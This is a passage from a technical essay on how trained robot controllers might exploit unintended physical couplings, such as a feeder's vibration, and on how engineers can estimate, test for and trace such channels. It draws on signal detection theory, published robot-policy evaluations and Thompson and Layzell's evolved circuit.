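Suppose first that the controller knows the phase of the vibration, which is the point in its cycle that the feeder has reached at each moment. *Coherent Detection*, a set of university lecture notes, derives the best procedure. The controller multiplies each reading by what the vibration would contribute at that instant, adds up the results and checks whether the total is more than halfway to the value expected from a loaded feeder. Over N readings, the vibration raises the total by A²N/2 on average, while noise spreads it by σA√(N/2). The ratio of these is

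d′ = (A/σ) √(N/2)

The controller is wrong only when noise exceeds half the gap, so its accuracy is Φ(d′/2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For one second of readings, d′ is 0.1 × √500, or 2.24, and the accuracy is 0.87. The value of information is 0.87 − 0.50 = 0.37.

| Readings | Time | d′ | Accuracy, phase known | Accuracy, phase unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
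| 10 | 0.01 s | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.1 s | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 1 s | 2.24 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 4,000 | 4 s | 4.47 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

A real controller would seldom have access to the phase. It can instead multiply the readings by each of two 50 Hz waves a quarter of a cycle apart, sum each set of products, square the two sums and add them. *Detecting Parametric Signals in Noise Having Exactly Known Pdf/Pmf* shows that this is the best method when every phase is equally likely. The last column of the table follows from the formulas in *Non-coherent Detection of an AM Signal in Additive White Gaussian Noise*.

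Those notes also give a rule of thumb that a detector needs a d′ about 0.4 higher to perform equally well when the phase is unknown. Hill (1965) found a similar difference in a study of submarine detection, *Detection of Sonar Sinusoids of Unknown Frequency and Known or Unknown Phase*. To detect 90% of signals with one false alarm in 10,000, a receiver needed a d′ of 5.15 when the phase was known and 5.6 when it was unknown.

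The rule is too optimistic for weak signals or less demanding standards. LNTwww's *Coherent and Non-Coherent On-Off Keying* gives figures that correspond to a d′ of 3, where an unknown phase raises the error rate from 6.68% to 12.25%. For the feeder, an unknown phase raises the d′ needed for an accuracy of 0.87 by nearly 0.7, which takes about 1,700 readings instead of 1,000. With only 100 readings, it reduces the gain over guessing from 0.14 to 0.04.

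These figures assume a controller that responds to exactly the right frequency. A controller that measures only total shaking does much worse, because the feeder raises the average squared reading by just 0.5%. After four seconds it would be right about 54% of the time, and it would need nearly seven minutes to reach 87%. Real noise is also rarely white. If the accelerometer's wiring picks up mains hum at 50 Hz, the feeder will be harder to detect than the table indicates.

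The signal's value also depends on how much reward the arm loses by reaching wrongly or by waiting. If the arm can correct a wrong reach and lose only 0.2, the signal is worth a fifth as much. If each second of waiting reduces the reward by 0.1 and the phase is unknown, listening for one second gives an expected reward of 0.68, compared with 0.50 for guessing immediately. Listening for four seconds gives 0.57. If the arm has to wait anyway, listening doesn't reduce its reward any further.

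### Would training find it?

The arithmetic gives the score of an ideal controller, which training may never approach. One limit is memory. The network that Kumar and colleagues trained to estimate a walking robot's situation received the last 50 time steps. With 50 accelerometer readings and an unknown phase, the best possible accuracy in the feeder task is about 0.52, which is too low to be of much use.

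A controller with a recurrent memory, which carries numbers forward from step to step, can do better without storing the readings. It can keep two running totals, treat them as the coordinates of a point, rotate the point by 18 degrees for each reading and add the new reading to one of them. The point's distance from the origin then measures the strength of the 50 Hz vibration, so two stored numbers are enough to combine seconds of readings. Training still has to produce this arrangement, and many training programs send corrections back through only a limited number of steps, which makes patterns that span many steps hard to learn.

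Memory also complicates the graphical test. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) extends the test to several decisions, for controllers that remember the past observations that matter. The diagram has an arrow for each earlier observation that a later decision can use. In *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024), Carey, Lee and Evans considered controllers that forget some of the observations that matter. They proved that some of the conditions in a proposed test are necessary, but whether the others are necessary remains open. An engineer can still trust that test when it rules a signal out, but a signal it does not rule out might also be worthless.

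The correlation must also last through training. If somebody swaps the two feeders for part of the time, so that the vibration indicates the left bin in a share s of the trials and the right bin in the rest, a detector with accuracy p that always treats vibration as a sign of the left bin succeeds at a rate of

½ + (2s − 1)(p − ½)

With p at 0.78 and the feeders swapped for a quarter of the trials, this is 0.64. If each position is used for half the trials, it is 0.5 and the signal is useless. However, the order of the trials matters. If the feeders stay in one position for weeks, training can adapt to that arrangement and then to the new one after the swap, so the final controller may rely heavily on the feeders' last position.

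The phase can vary between trials without spoiling the signal, but the frequency must stay fairly constant. According to Hill's analysis, a detector that listens for one second responds little to a vibration more than 2 Hz from its own frequency. It can monitor several frequencies at once, and each doubling of their number lowers d′ by only 0.1 to 0.2, at least for strong signals. A mains-driven feeder would easily be stable enough. Bird and Layzell compare evolved circuits that rely on very particular conditions with organisms that can specialise because their habitats do not change.

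The improvement must also be large enough to distinguish from chance variation between trials. Each reach scores 0 or 1, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.5. If one controller is more accurate than another by g, it takes roughly 2/g² trials of each for the difference to reach two standard errors. A controller that uses one second of the feeder's signal gains 0.28 over guessing, which takes about 26 trials of each to detect. With a tenth of a second, the gain is 0.04 and detecting it takes 1,250 trials. With a hundredth of a second, it takes about 95,000.

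These figures compare finished detectors with guessing, but training does not start with a finished detector. A network that initially combines 1,000 readings with random weights gets, on average, no more signal relative to noise than it would from a single reading. By the same formula, it would take more than five million trials to detect the first faint advantage. That overstates the difficulty for methods that adjust every weight after every trial, because they learn more from each trial. But it suggests that training could easily miss a signal that would be very useful to a finished controller. The simplest linear controller would learn nothing from the raw readings, because when the phase varies, each reading averages zero whether or not the feeder is running.

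A steady shift, such as the one vibration rectification produces, is much easier to learn because a single weight can make use of it. Vibration is also much easier to learn from if the designer's software already reports its strength at each frequency, because the controller then doesn't have to learn that calculation. An engineer should therefore rank couplings by how directly they appear in the inputs as well as by how much information they carry.

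Finally, the controller may have an easier way to earn the same reward. Suppose a camera identifies the correct bin 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to the accelerometer's noise. Adding one second of vibration data, even with a known phase, raises the accuracy only to about 96.4%. The vibration signal's value of information falls from 0.37 to 0.014, although the graphical test still doesn't rule the signal out. In the case of Layzell's evolved radio, by contrast, the intended solution was the hard one.

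Which signal is easier to use can also change during training. A network may need many thousands of images before it can recognise a part in a bin, and until then the vibration may be its best clue. Once it has learned to use both, further training may do little to make it stop using the vibration. This is a guess, but it is a reason not to dismiss a coupling just because a good camera eventually makes it redundant.

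### Controllers trained in simulation

Bird and Layzell argue that evolving a new kind of sensor in simulation is practically impossible because a simulator contains only the couplings that somebody wrote into it. They consider the objection that a sensor could still be new from the simulated agent's perspective, but reply that the agent only selects from a finite list that the programmer drew up. A physical device can respond to disturbances that nobody has listed.

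Someone inspecting a robot doesn't need to decide what counts as a new sensor. In the feeder task, if nothing in the simulator makes the accelerometer's readings vary with the contents of the bins, their value of information is zero, and training can't use the coupling. But there are a few ways the simulator might include the coupling anyway.

The simulator may contain a coupling that its programmer never noticed. Physics engines commonly keep solid objects apart with small corrections at every step, which can make a resting part jitter. If the simulated bins and arm stand on the same table, that jitter might reach the simulated accelerometer. Or the program might take one more step to place a part on the left, which would start those trials slightly late. In both cases the programmer specified the coupling by writing the code, as Bird and Layzell say, but did not foresee it.

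A controller that relies on such an artefact will usually do badly on the real robot, which makes the problem visible. The problem is harder to notice if the artefact resembles something real. A network that learned to associate simulated jitter with the left bin might respond the same way to a real feeder's vibration, even though the simulator did not model feeder vibration.

Jakobi's *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* gives sufficient conditions for an evolved controller to transfer from simulation to reality. It also describes how to build simulations in which controllers must meet those conditions to score reliably. Jakobi says engineers use simulation because one evolutionary run typically involves hundreds of thousands of assessments. At ten seconds each, 200,000 assessments on a real robot would take 23 days nonstop.

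Later training on the real robot removes the protection, because the real couplings are then present while the weights change. Learning to use a coupling could also take less than 23 days. A controller that learned in simulation to judge rough ground from vibration can already do much of the processing needed to detect a feeder. Training may only have to connect that processing to the choice of bin. An advantage of 0.28 shows up in a few dozen trials, and an hour of fine-tuning at ten seconds a trial provides 360.

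Real data can also bring a coupling into the simulator. Some engineers record a real sensor's noise and add it to the simulated readings. If they recorded it with the feeder running and replay it only in trials with a part on the left, the vibration in the simulated readings indicates the bin. If they replay the recordings at random, the vibration is still there but no longer indicates the bin. Bird and Layzell's argument is harder to apply to a simulator that is a neural network trained on recordings from real robots. Nobody writes down how each stimulus affects each sensor in such a simulator, so its builders have no list of couplings to check. It could reproduce any coupling in its recordings that helped it predict the next reading.

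## Testing whether a trained controller uses a channel

Estimates can rank a robot's couplings, but only tests on the finished controller can show which ones it learned to use. A tester would normally run four tests in this order: withhold the specified information, replay the logged inputs, change one physical condition, and reverse the correlation between the suspected cue and the right answer. The example is again the arm that reaches for a part in the left or right bin, next to a feeder that vibrates when the left bin is loaded. An ideal controller chooses the correct bin 87% of the time using only one second of vibration readings and a known phase.

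### Withholding the specified information

Suppose the arm also has a camera that shows the bins. The tester puts a screen in front of the bins, tosses a coin to decide which one to load, and records which way the arm reaches. A controller with no other information will be right about half the time. If it is right in 44 of 50 trials, it is getting information from another source. The test doesn't identify that source, which could be the vibration, another sensor or a sound the tester makes while loading.

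Chance performance is harder to define in more complicated tasks. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, removed the written instruction from vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated tasks. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, still completed 98.2% of trials in the Object group of tasks, but only 10.0% in the Goal group. *LangForce* (2026) attributes the difference to the scenes. Each scene in Object corresponds to a single task, so the image is enough to identify the task, while in Goal several tasks share one scene. A high score without the instruction is therefore evidence of a hidden channel only if the remaining specified inputs are not enough to identify the task.

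A low score is also ambiguous. *LangForce* reports that a model trained without any language completed 90.2% of trials in a third group, Spatial, so its pictures contain nearly all the information a robot needs. Yet when Fang and colleagues removed the instructions from π₀, which had been trained with them, its success in Spatial fell from 96.8% to 28.0%. Either π₀ had not learned to identify the task from the picture, or the missing instruction disrupted its behavior. Similarly, an arm that fails with its camera blacked out might still be able to use the feeder. If the controller saw closed bins in training, a picture of them is a better substitute than a black frame.

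The result of withholding an input can depend on what replaces it. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) blanked the instruction, found that OpenVLA-OFT's success on the Object task suite was largely unchanged, and concluded that such models tend to ignore language. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) replaced the instruction with random sentences and found lower success in all four models tested. The studies differed in both the models and the replacement text, and a random sentence can mislead a robot as well as deprive it of the correct instruction.

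### Replaying the logged inputs

In a replay test, the tester logs everything the controller receives during a run, along with its memory at the start. The tester then reruns the controller on the log, away from the robot, and compares the new actions with the original ones.

If the replayed actions match the recorded ones, any outside influence on the actions in those runs came through the logged inputs, not through a route that bypasses the log, such as electrical noise that disturbs the processor. A controller that used the feeder's vibration would still produce a match, because the accelerometer log includes that vibration.

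Replaying logged data can reproduce a program's original output exactly. ArduPilot's *Testing with Replay* describes a drone software tool that runs logged data through the program that estimates the drone's position and orientation. Developers use it to confirm that a code change has no effect. In one example from a simulated flight, a script checked 30,166 messages and found no errors.

Mismatches are also common, and many have innocent causes. PX4's *System-wide Replay*, a guide for another drone program, says that users must identify every input and log it at full rate, and that gaps in the log harm the replay. A reply in the PX4 forum thread *EKF2 replay not determenistic* attributes differences between replays to changes in timing and in the order in which the computer runs tasks. A "lockstep" setting forces a fixed order. In another thread, *EKF2 replay results don't match*, a user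 replayed a flight with unchanged settings and could not reproduce the logged estimates.

The tester should therefore replay the same log twice before comparing a replay with the original. If the two replays differ, the cause is in the replay, often an uncontrolled random seed. π₀ and similar models start each action from random noise, so the log has to include that noise too. Once the replays agree, a very small difference from the original is probably due to rounding. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven digits, and different processors may round the last one differently. However, a controller with memory can amplify this error over time.

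A larger difference points to timing, unlogged state or the hardware. The tester can then compare the mismatch with the feeder on and off. If the mismatch grows whenever the feeder runs, the feeder is probably affecting the controller by a route the log doesn't cover. This comparison also works for an analogue circuit, whose noise rules out an exact match.

### Changing one physical condition

*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) states formally what it means for a controller to ignore a shortcut:

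P(a | u, v) = P(a | u)

Here a is the action, u is the feature that should determine it, and v is the shortcut. For the arm, u is the part's position as the camera shows it, and v is the vibration. An intervention test changes v while keeping u the same and checks whether a changes.

The tester disconnects the feeder's vibrator in half the trials, chosen at random. If the arm relies entirely on vibration, its success rate falls from 87% to 50% in those trials. The controller treats a still feeder as a sign that the left bin is empty, so with the vibrator disconnected it reaches right in 87% of trials. It finds 87% of the parts on the right but only 13% of those on the left, so a tester who loaded only the right bin would see no drop in success.

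Running trials in random order prevents a slow change, such as the motors warming up, from coinciding with the condition under test. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from a team at the Toyota Research Institute, compares controllers on real robots in blind, randomised trials, with 50 trials per task, controller and condition. Blinding is harder with a feeder that the operator can hear, but a second person can score silent videos.

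Motor temperature is easy to set in simulation. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) started a simulated four-legged robot's motors at 30, 50 or 58 °C and ran 300 trials on each type of terrain. With a controller that received motor temperature as a specified input, the robot drifted off course in about 70% of trials on stairs when its motors started hot, turning in a way that slowed their heating.

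The comparison controller had no temperature input, but its results also worsened at 58 °C, where about 70% of its trials counted as overheated. A trial counted as overheated whenever a motor passed the temperature limit, so the score could worsen even if the robot walked exactly as it did when cool. The tester should therefore compare the controller's actions as well as its scores.

Such tests are harder to run on real robots. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) reports that outdoor conditions made it impossible to start every run at the same motor temperature. For the arm, a small heating pad on the force sensor would let the tester warm the sensor while the motors stay cool. Watching whether a robot keeps itself cool cannot replace such a test, because *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (2026) describes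 a reward that makes walking controllers "thermally aware" even though they do not observe temperature.

### False alarms

A change in one condition can harm a controller that uses its sensors only as its designer intended. If heat shifts the force sensor's readings by 10%, for example, an arm that uses force as intended will press too hard or too lightly. In *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026), constant errors in the joint encoders or in the motors' movements reduced a controller's success rate from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

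Swapping the robot can have the same result. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *SPACE*, trained a controller on 50 demonstrations of a Franka arm lifting a box from the floor onto a desk. It succeeded in 98% of 50 trials on the original arm but 18% on another. The two arms were the same model, made two years apart, and had the same control software and gravity settings.

Lee, Jeon and colleagues traced much of this problem to how the arms moved, although it looks like reliance on some peculiarity of one arm's sensors. When they replayed one recorded sequence of commands 50 times, the original arm deviated from the recorded path by 6.3 mm on average and the second arm by 32.6 mm. When they trained the model to output the desired movement and added a small program that adjusted the commands for each arm, success on the second arm was 84%. The original controller depended on how its arm responded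 to commands, but that response gave it no information about where the box was.

A comparison controller helps to identify false alarms. Ideally, it has the same design and training as the original, except that the feeder's vibration was random with respect to the part's position. If heating the force sensor or changing the arm harms both controllers equally, the cause is unlikely to be the vibration channel, which only the original could have learned to use. Training a second controller takes much more work, though, and reversing the correlation between vibration and position often makes it unnecessary.

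### Reversing the correlation

The tester connects the feeder's vibrator to a switch and runs it only when the part is in the right-hand bin. The vibrator still runs in half the trials, at the same strength and in the same place, so the arm experiences as much vibration as before, and only the relation between the vibration and the correct bin has changed. A controller that relies on the vibration alone will now go to the wrong bin 87% of the time.

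The table compares this controller with two others. One optimally combines the vibration with a camera that is right 95% of the time. The other uses only the camera, but the feeder shakes it when running, which reduces its accuracy to 80%. The figures follow from the assumptions of the original feeder example.

| Controller | Cue as trained | Feeder off | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses vibration only | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
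| Uses camera and vibration | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Uses camera only, which vibration disturbs | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The last controller depends on the feeder, because its success changes when the feeder stops, but reversing the cue does not affect it. For the controller that combines both signals, vibration adds only 1.4 percentage points to the success rate while the cue is reliable, but reversing the cue lowers the rate by about 41 points. A channel that barely improves performance can therefore cause most of a robot's failures after somebody rearranges the room.

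Success rates alone are not enough when a robot can fail in more than two ways, as Gerigk and colleagues' crossed experiments showed. Fang and colleagues placed a robot in a familiar simulated scene, asked for a different, feasible task, and counted how often it completed the requested task and how often it completed the one it had learned in that scene. π₀.₅, the successor to π₀, completed the requested task in 13.2% of trials and the learned task in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. The high rates for the learned task are evidence that the scene was guiding the robot's actions, since a robot that was simply failing at the requested task would seldom complete the learned one by accident.

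In another test, removing the object that belonged to the old task raised average success on the requested tasks from 20% to 40%. This supports the same explanation, but less strongly than the completed old tasks do, because a less cluttered scene is probably easier anyway.

Some conditions are hard to reverse. If a motor always warms up during a shift, the tester can't easily make it cool down instead. But the tester can start some shifts with the motor already warm, so that its temperature no longer indicates how much time has passed.

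### How many trials

For two conditions with n trials each and success rates p₁ and p₂, the difference in standard errors is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

With 50 trials in each condition, a fall from 0.87 to 0.50 gives a z of about 4.3. Chance would very rarely produce a difference that large, so an afternoon of testing is enough to detect a controller that relies heavily on the feeder.

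A weak channel takes far more work. Given only a tenth of a second of readings and no knowledge of the phase, the best controller reaches 0.54. To have an 80% probability of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, the tester needs

n = k · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials per condition, where k is 6.2 if only a fall counts and 7.8 if a change in either direction does. For 0.54 against 0.50, this is about 1,900 or 2,400. (The earlier estimate of 1,250 gives only about an even chance of detecting the difference in either direction.) At ten seconds a reach, 1,900 trials in each condition take almost 11 hours. With 50 trials per condition, the tester would detect this channel only about one time in nine, so a negative result would mean very little.

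Reversing the cue lowers the success rate to 0.46, whereas stopping the feeder lowers it to 0.50. Reversal therefore doubles the difference to be detected and reduces the number of trials needed to about 480 per condition.

Testers often want to stop as soon as the result looks clear. If they run an ordinary significance test after every trial and stop when it passes, they will get false positives far more than 5% of the time. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a test that allows repeated checking and adapts the number of trials to how close the two success rates are. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends this approach to scores that are more informative than success or failure, which can reduce the number of trials. For the arm, such a score might be how far it has moved toward one bin after half a second.

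Testing many couplings creates a similar problem. If none of the eleven couplings on the sample list for one arm affected the controller, testing each at the 5% level would give a 43% chance of at least one false positive, assuming independent tests. A standard remedy, the Holm correction, requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/11, the next below 0.05/10, and so on. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), a simulated evaluation of how robots cope with changes during a task, applies this correction across its tests of individual controllers.

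### How published evaluations vary conditions

Several recent evaluations change one condition at a time. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) classify the changes a robot might face and test many of them on real arms. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) pairs each changed trial with an unchanged one and checks afterwards that the starting states and random seeds matched. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) fixes every starting state and change before testing any controller. It also repeats some evaluations to measure how much the controller's own randomness affects the results.

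| Evaluation | Setting | Conditions varied singly | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Real arm | 55 changes to 4 tasks, including camera position, surface height and object size | 5 trials per condition and model |
| Lee, Jeon and colleagues | Real arm | Robot, control rate, box weight, controller gains | 50 trials per condition; 20 for gains |
| Fei and colleagues | Simulation | Layout, camera, robot's starting pose, instruction, light, background, image noise | Ten models; separate tests with inputs removed |
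| *RoboCasa-Shift* | Simulation | Four factors at three strengths | 20 matched pairs per task and condition |
| *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* | Simulation | Camera, light, starting pose, image quality, motor response, wording | Three strengths; one further condition changes everything together |
| *CALVIN-MAX* | Simulation | Changes to the scene, objects or robot | No change, change during the task, or change from the start |

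Gao and colleagues ran five trials per condition, which suits a broad survey, and they pooled related conditions before comparing models. But five trials give little evidence about any single condition. Even if a robot fails all five, the 95% Wilson interval for its true success rate extends up to 43%.

The three versions in *CALVIN-MAX* would be useful for testing a controller with memory. If the feeder stops halfway through a trial, the controller may already have selected a bin. Stopping the feeder before the trial begins rules this out, and comparing the two cases shows when the information matters.

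Real trials never begin in exactly the same state. According to *CLIFT* (2026), small differences in object placement, lighting or hardware wear can change the difficulty of a task considerably. It uses the same set of arrangements for every comparison, with 100 trials per task. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tests its controllers on two robots that contributed no training data, with 60 trials on each. A controller that relied on a hidden channel specific to the training robots would probably perform worse on both.

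These designs would work equally well for vibration or heat. Gao and colleagues list temperature among the hidden conditions that could affect behaviour, but neither of their case studies varies it. The sensor condition in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* corrupts only images.

### What the tests can miss

A controller can lose one source of information and still succeed by using another. Fei and colleagues blacked out the camera that viewed the whole scene, and three models with another camera on the wrist still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials. With both cameras black, success fell almost to zero. Similarly, an arm that uses the feeder's vibration only when its camera image is unclear will appear not to use it in tests done in good light. The tester should therefore repeat the intervention and reversal tests with the camera screened. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) notes more generally that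 tests of single factors often miss weaknesses that appear only when several factors change together.

A channel may also be active only in the room where the controller trained. If the arm learned beside a feeder and the tester works in another building, the feeder's vibration isn't there to stop or reverse. Testing should start in the training room, with the neighbouring machines running as they did during training. If that room is no longer available, a recording of its vibration played through a mechanical shaker is a partial substitute.

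Moving a controller between rooms is informative only if the same task runs in both. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), which tests controllers on a group of low-cost arms, ran each task in only one work cell and describes whether its results would hold in another as an open question. It also reports that a camera in one cell was misaligned for every controller except one. The misalignment could have lowered the other controllers' scores.

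The measuring equipment can alter the result. Some of Layzell's evolved circuits needed an oscilloscope to work, so they would have passed any test in which it stayed connected. Others stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron. An ordinary robot is less delicate, but logging every input at full rate takes processor time and may delay the control loop. Before any other test, the tester should check whether the robot succeeds as often with the instruments and logging off as with them on.

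## Tracing the path a signal takes

A reversal test can prove that a feeder's vibration guides an arm's reach, but it can't show whether the vibration enters through the accelerometer, a cable or a shaking camera bracket, or what the controller then does with it. The most thorough attempt to trace such an influence all the way through a controller is probably still Thompson and Layzell's 1999 analysis of the tone discriminator, the evolved circuit that distinguished 1 kHz from 10 kHz without a clock.

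### The tone discriminator, three years on

In 1996 Thompson fixed cells at constant values to find which ones mattered. These included the "grey cells" (shaded grey in his diagram), which had no connected path to the output. Fixing certain cells in the top-left corner lowered the score too little each time for the program to detect, so it fixed all of them, and the combined damage was obvious. He had to test those cells by hand, watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time for stray spikes.

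By 1999 he and Layzell had also loaded the circuit onto a second chip of the same type, where it performed worse, as he had suspected it would. They then drew the circuit as if every cell were an ordinary logic gate. This was a useful first approximation, although the circuit's feedback loops break the rules that make gates behave digitally. In many of the gates, one input could make the others irrelevant, as when a 0 entering an AND gate forces its output to 0. Whenever the circuit's input was high, a cascade of these gates broke every feedback loop in two of the circuit's three parts, A and B. All the gates there settled within 20 nanoseconds and did not change until the input went low. Part C, which supplied the output, contained a single loop that normally settled too.

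They next tried single pulses. Each pulse lasts 500 microseconds in a 1 kHz square wave and 50 microseconds in a 10 kHz wave. The circuit could distinguish a long pulse from a short one after a single pulse, although evolution had never required this, and it gave its answer within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end. The length of the gaps between pulses did not affect the answer. The logic diagram could not explain how the circuit measured pulse length, since a circuit whose gates do not switch during a pulse has no way to time it.

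Perhaps the gates were not really still. Chips of this type draw power mainly when their internal voltages change, so the power supply gives a rough record of activity, and it fell to its resting level during the pulse. Thompson and Layzell also routed internal signals, one at a time, to an outside pin. The extra wiring sometimes altered or destroyed the circuit's behaviour, but they managed to watch at least one signal from each loop while the circuit still worked, and saw no activity. Very brief pulses might have been circulating without ever reaching the pin, so they built a trap for them out of two cells. It caught nothing. (They list a tuned radio receiver as another way to detect activity inside a chip that is hard to probe.)

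The researchers could not reproduce the behaviour in simulation, however they varied the delays and stray capacitances. They also could not reproduce it with a copy built from separate chips, wired the way the FPGA implements its gates. These failures suggested that the timing depended on some property of the FPGA's silicon that neither the simulation nor the copy included.

Thompson and Layzell learned more from the evolutionary record. They went back to the first circuit in the run that responded to frequency. Its output stayed low during a pulse and then oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower frequency. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams, and the mutations between them had changed only details such as where a cell took an input it did not use.

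Thompson and Layzell found similar oscillations inside part A of the final circuit. The length of the pulse determines the state from which part A starts oscillating when the pulse ends. That state shapes the first 100 nanoseconds of oscillation, and parts B and C turn the difference into a steady high or low output. Thompson and Layzell simulated B and C successfully and found that the delays on the connections from A were crucial. The grey cells, which have no path to the output, all lay on those connections or right beside them. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells on the chip. So the grey cells were fine-tuning the delays of their neighbours' signals.

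The researchers never found out how part A keeps a trace of the pulse's length while no gate is switching. They ruled out circulating pulses and other circuit activity, gates staying at a level between 0 and 1, and the circuit warming itself during the pulse. They guessed that an unidentified stray capacitance keeps the trace by slowly charging or discharging.

Even so, the analysis gave reason to expect the circuit to keep working. Each circuit was tested for only five seconds during evolution, so one that misbehaved once a week would have passed. Thompson and Layzell showed that every high half-cycle of the input forces the gates back to the same stable state, so problems are very unlikely to build up slowly. An inspector may be able to give a similar assurance about a robot without explaining everything inside it.

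### Finding the input that carries the influence

A neural network on an ordinary processor is much easier to probe than Thompson's chip. If replaying the logged inputs reproduces the robot's actions, the signal that influenced them is somewhere in the log, and an engineer can record every value inside the network during the replay without disturbing the computation.

The equivalent of fixing a cell is to replace one input and recompute the action. *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026) describes doing this at 252 moments recorded from a walking robot's runs. At each moment, the researchers made six separate substitutions, such as a constant depth image or a motor state of zero, and measured the largest resulting change in any part of the action. The recorded runs stayed unchanged, so no substitution could affect a later step. One substitution set 82 numbers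 to zero at once, including the robot's commands and its previous actions. A large change in the action there would show that the group matters, but not which numbers in it are responsible.

Zero can also be a value that never occurred in the controller's training. For the arm with the two bins, a better substitute is the same sensor's record from another trial. The engineer takes the logs of two trials, one with the part on the left and one with it on the right, swaps their accelerometer records, and replays both logs from the beginning so that the controller's memory fills up normally. If the arm now reaches for the bin that matches the swapped accelerometer record, the vibration enters through the accelerometer. If it doesn't, the engineer tries another input, and then groups of inputs, since several of them may each carry a trace too weak to notice, like the cells in Thompson's top-left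 corner.

The same method works on part of a signal. At 1,000 readings a second, the accelerometer record covers frequencies up to 500 Hz. A filter that removes everything from 45 to 55 Hz takes out the feeder's 50 Hz vibration but only 2% of the sensor's white noise. If the arm then loses its preference for the correct bin, and removing 65 to 75 Hz instead has no effect, the controller is using frequencies near 50 Hz. When the frequency is unknown, the engineer can exchange half the range between the two logs, then repeat the process within the half that matters. Six rounds narrow the range from 500 Hz to about 8 Hz, as long as one band carries the whole effect. Aliasing can move a vibration to a different frequency in the log, so the band that matters may not match any machine in the room.

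A 50 Hz signal in the accelerometer record might also be mains hum in the wiring, which would need a different repair. To find out, the engineer can connect a second accelerometer of the same model to the same cable and rest it on soft foam. If the signal is just as strong, it is probably electrical. For a strain-gauge sensor, the engineer can do the same test by replacing the gauges with fixed resistors.

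### Attribution

Removing inputs one by one is slow when there are thousands, as in a camera image. Attribution methods estimate each input's share of an action without removing any. A simple one multiplies the input's difference from a reference value by the rate at which the action changes with that input.

This method can fail badly on the sort of channel at issue here. The best detector for a vibration of unknown phase keeps two running totals, X and Y, and responds to X² + Y². That sum changes with X at a rate of 2X and with Y at a rate of 2Y. When both totals are zero, the method therefore gives the accelerometer no credit, even though the detector is correctly reporting that the feeder is still.

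Many large robot models use attention, a mechanism by which one part of a network draws on information from others in varying proportions. *Encoded but Not in Control* adds up what each input contributes to the action through this mechanism. In π₀.₅, the written instruction's share was 26 to 28% on the LIBERO tasks but about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, another simulated collection. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence still cut success by about a third in both LIBERO's Object group (from 98.2% to 64.9%) and RoboTwin's standard setting (from 72.8% to 48.9%). The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it is a good reason to use such attribution only to decide which input to replace next.

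### Comparing training checkpoints

Engineers usually save copies of a network's weights, called checkpoints, during training, and these correspond to the ancestors of Thompson's circuit. An engineer can run the exchanged accelerometer records through a series of checkpoints to find the earliest one whose reach follows the vibration. With 1,000 checkpoints, repeatedly halving the range finds it in about ten tests, provided the controller never lost the behaviour after learning it. That condition may not hold. In Thompson's experiment, the best circuit responded almost perfectly to the 1 kHz tone by generation 1,100, but that response had disappeared by generation 1,400. It is therefore better to test checkpoints from across the whole run before starting to halve the range.

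The date of the change can help identify the signal's source even if the weights do not. If the change first appears in a checkpoint saved just after training moved from the simulator to the real arm, the source is probably something in the real room. The weights are harder to compare than Thompson's circuits because a single training step usually changes most of the weights in a network, while mutation flipped only a few bits of a circuit at a time.

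*Encoded but Not in Control* compares robot models before and after fine-tuning on robot tasks. It uses ten simulated scenes, each with six objects that the instruction could name, and splits the network's internal representation of the instruction into 12 components. For each component it calculates how much of the variation only the scene can explain, and how much only the named object can:

U_scene = R²(scene and object) − R²(object alone)

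U_object = R²(scene and object) − R²(scene alone)

R² is the share of the variation that a statistical model explains. After fine-tuning, the scene explained more of the variation in every component, and the named object explained less, at every layer analysed from the second onward. An engineer could run the same analysis on the arm, replacing the scene with the feeder's state and the object with the part's position. This would need trials in which the feeder's state and the part's position vary independently. A similar result would show that training had reorganised the network around the feeder, but not that this changed the arm's behaviour. The paper claims no causal link in its own case.

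Thompson and Layzell also suggest comparing slightly different circuits that all score well. For neural networks, the equivalent would be to compare controllers trained from different random starting weights. If only some of them follow the vibration, the engineer can look for what those have in common.

### Reading the internal state

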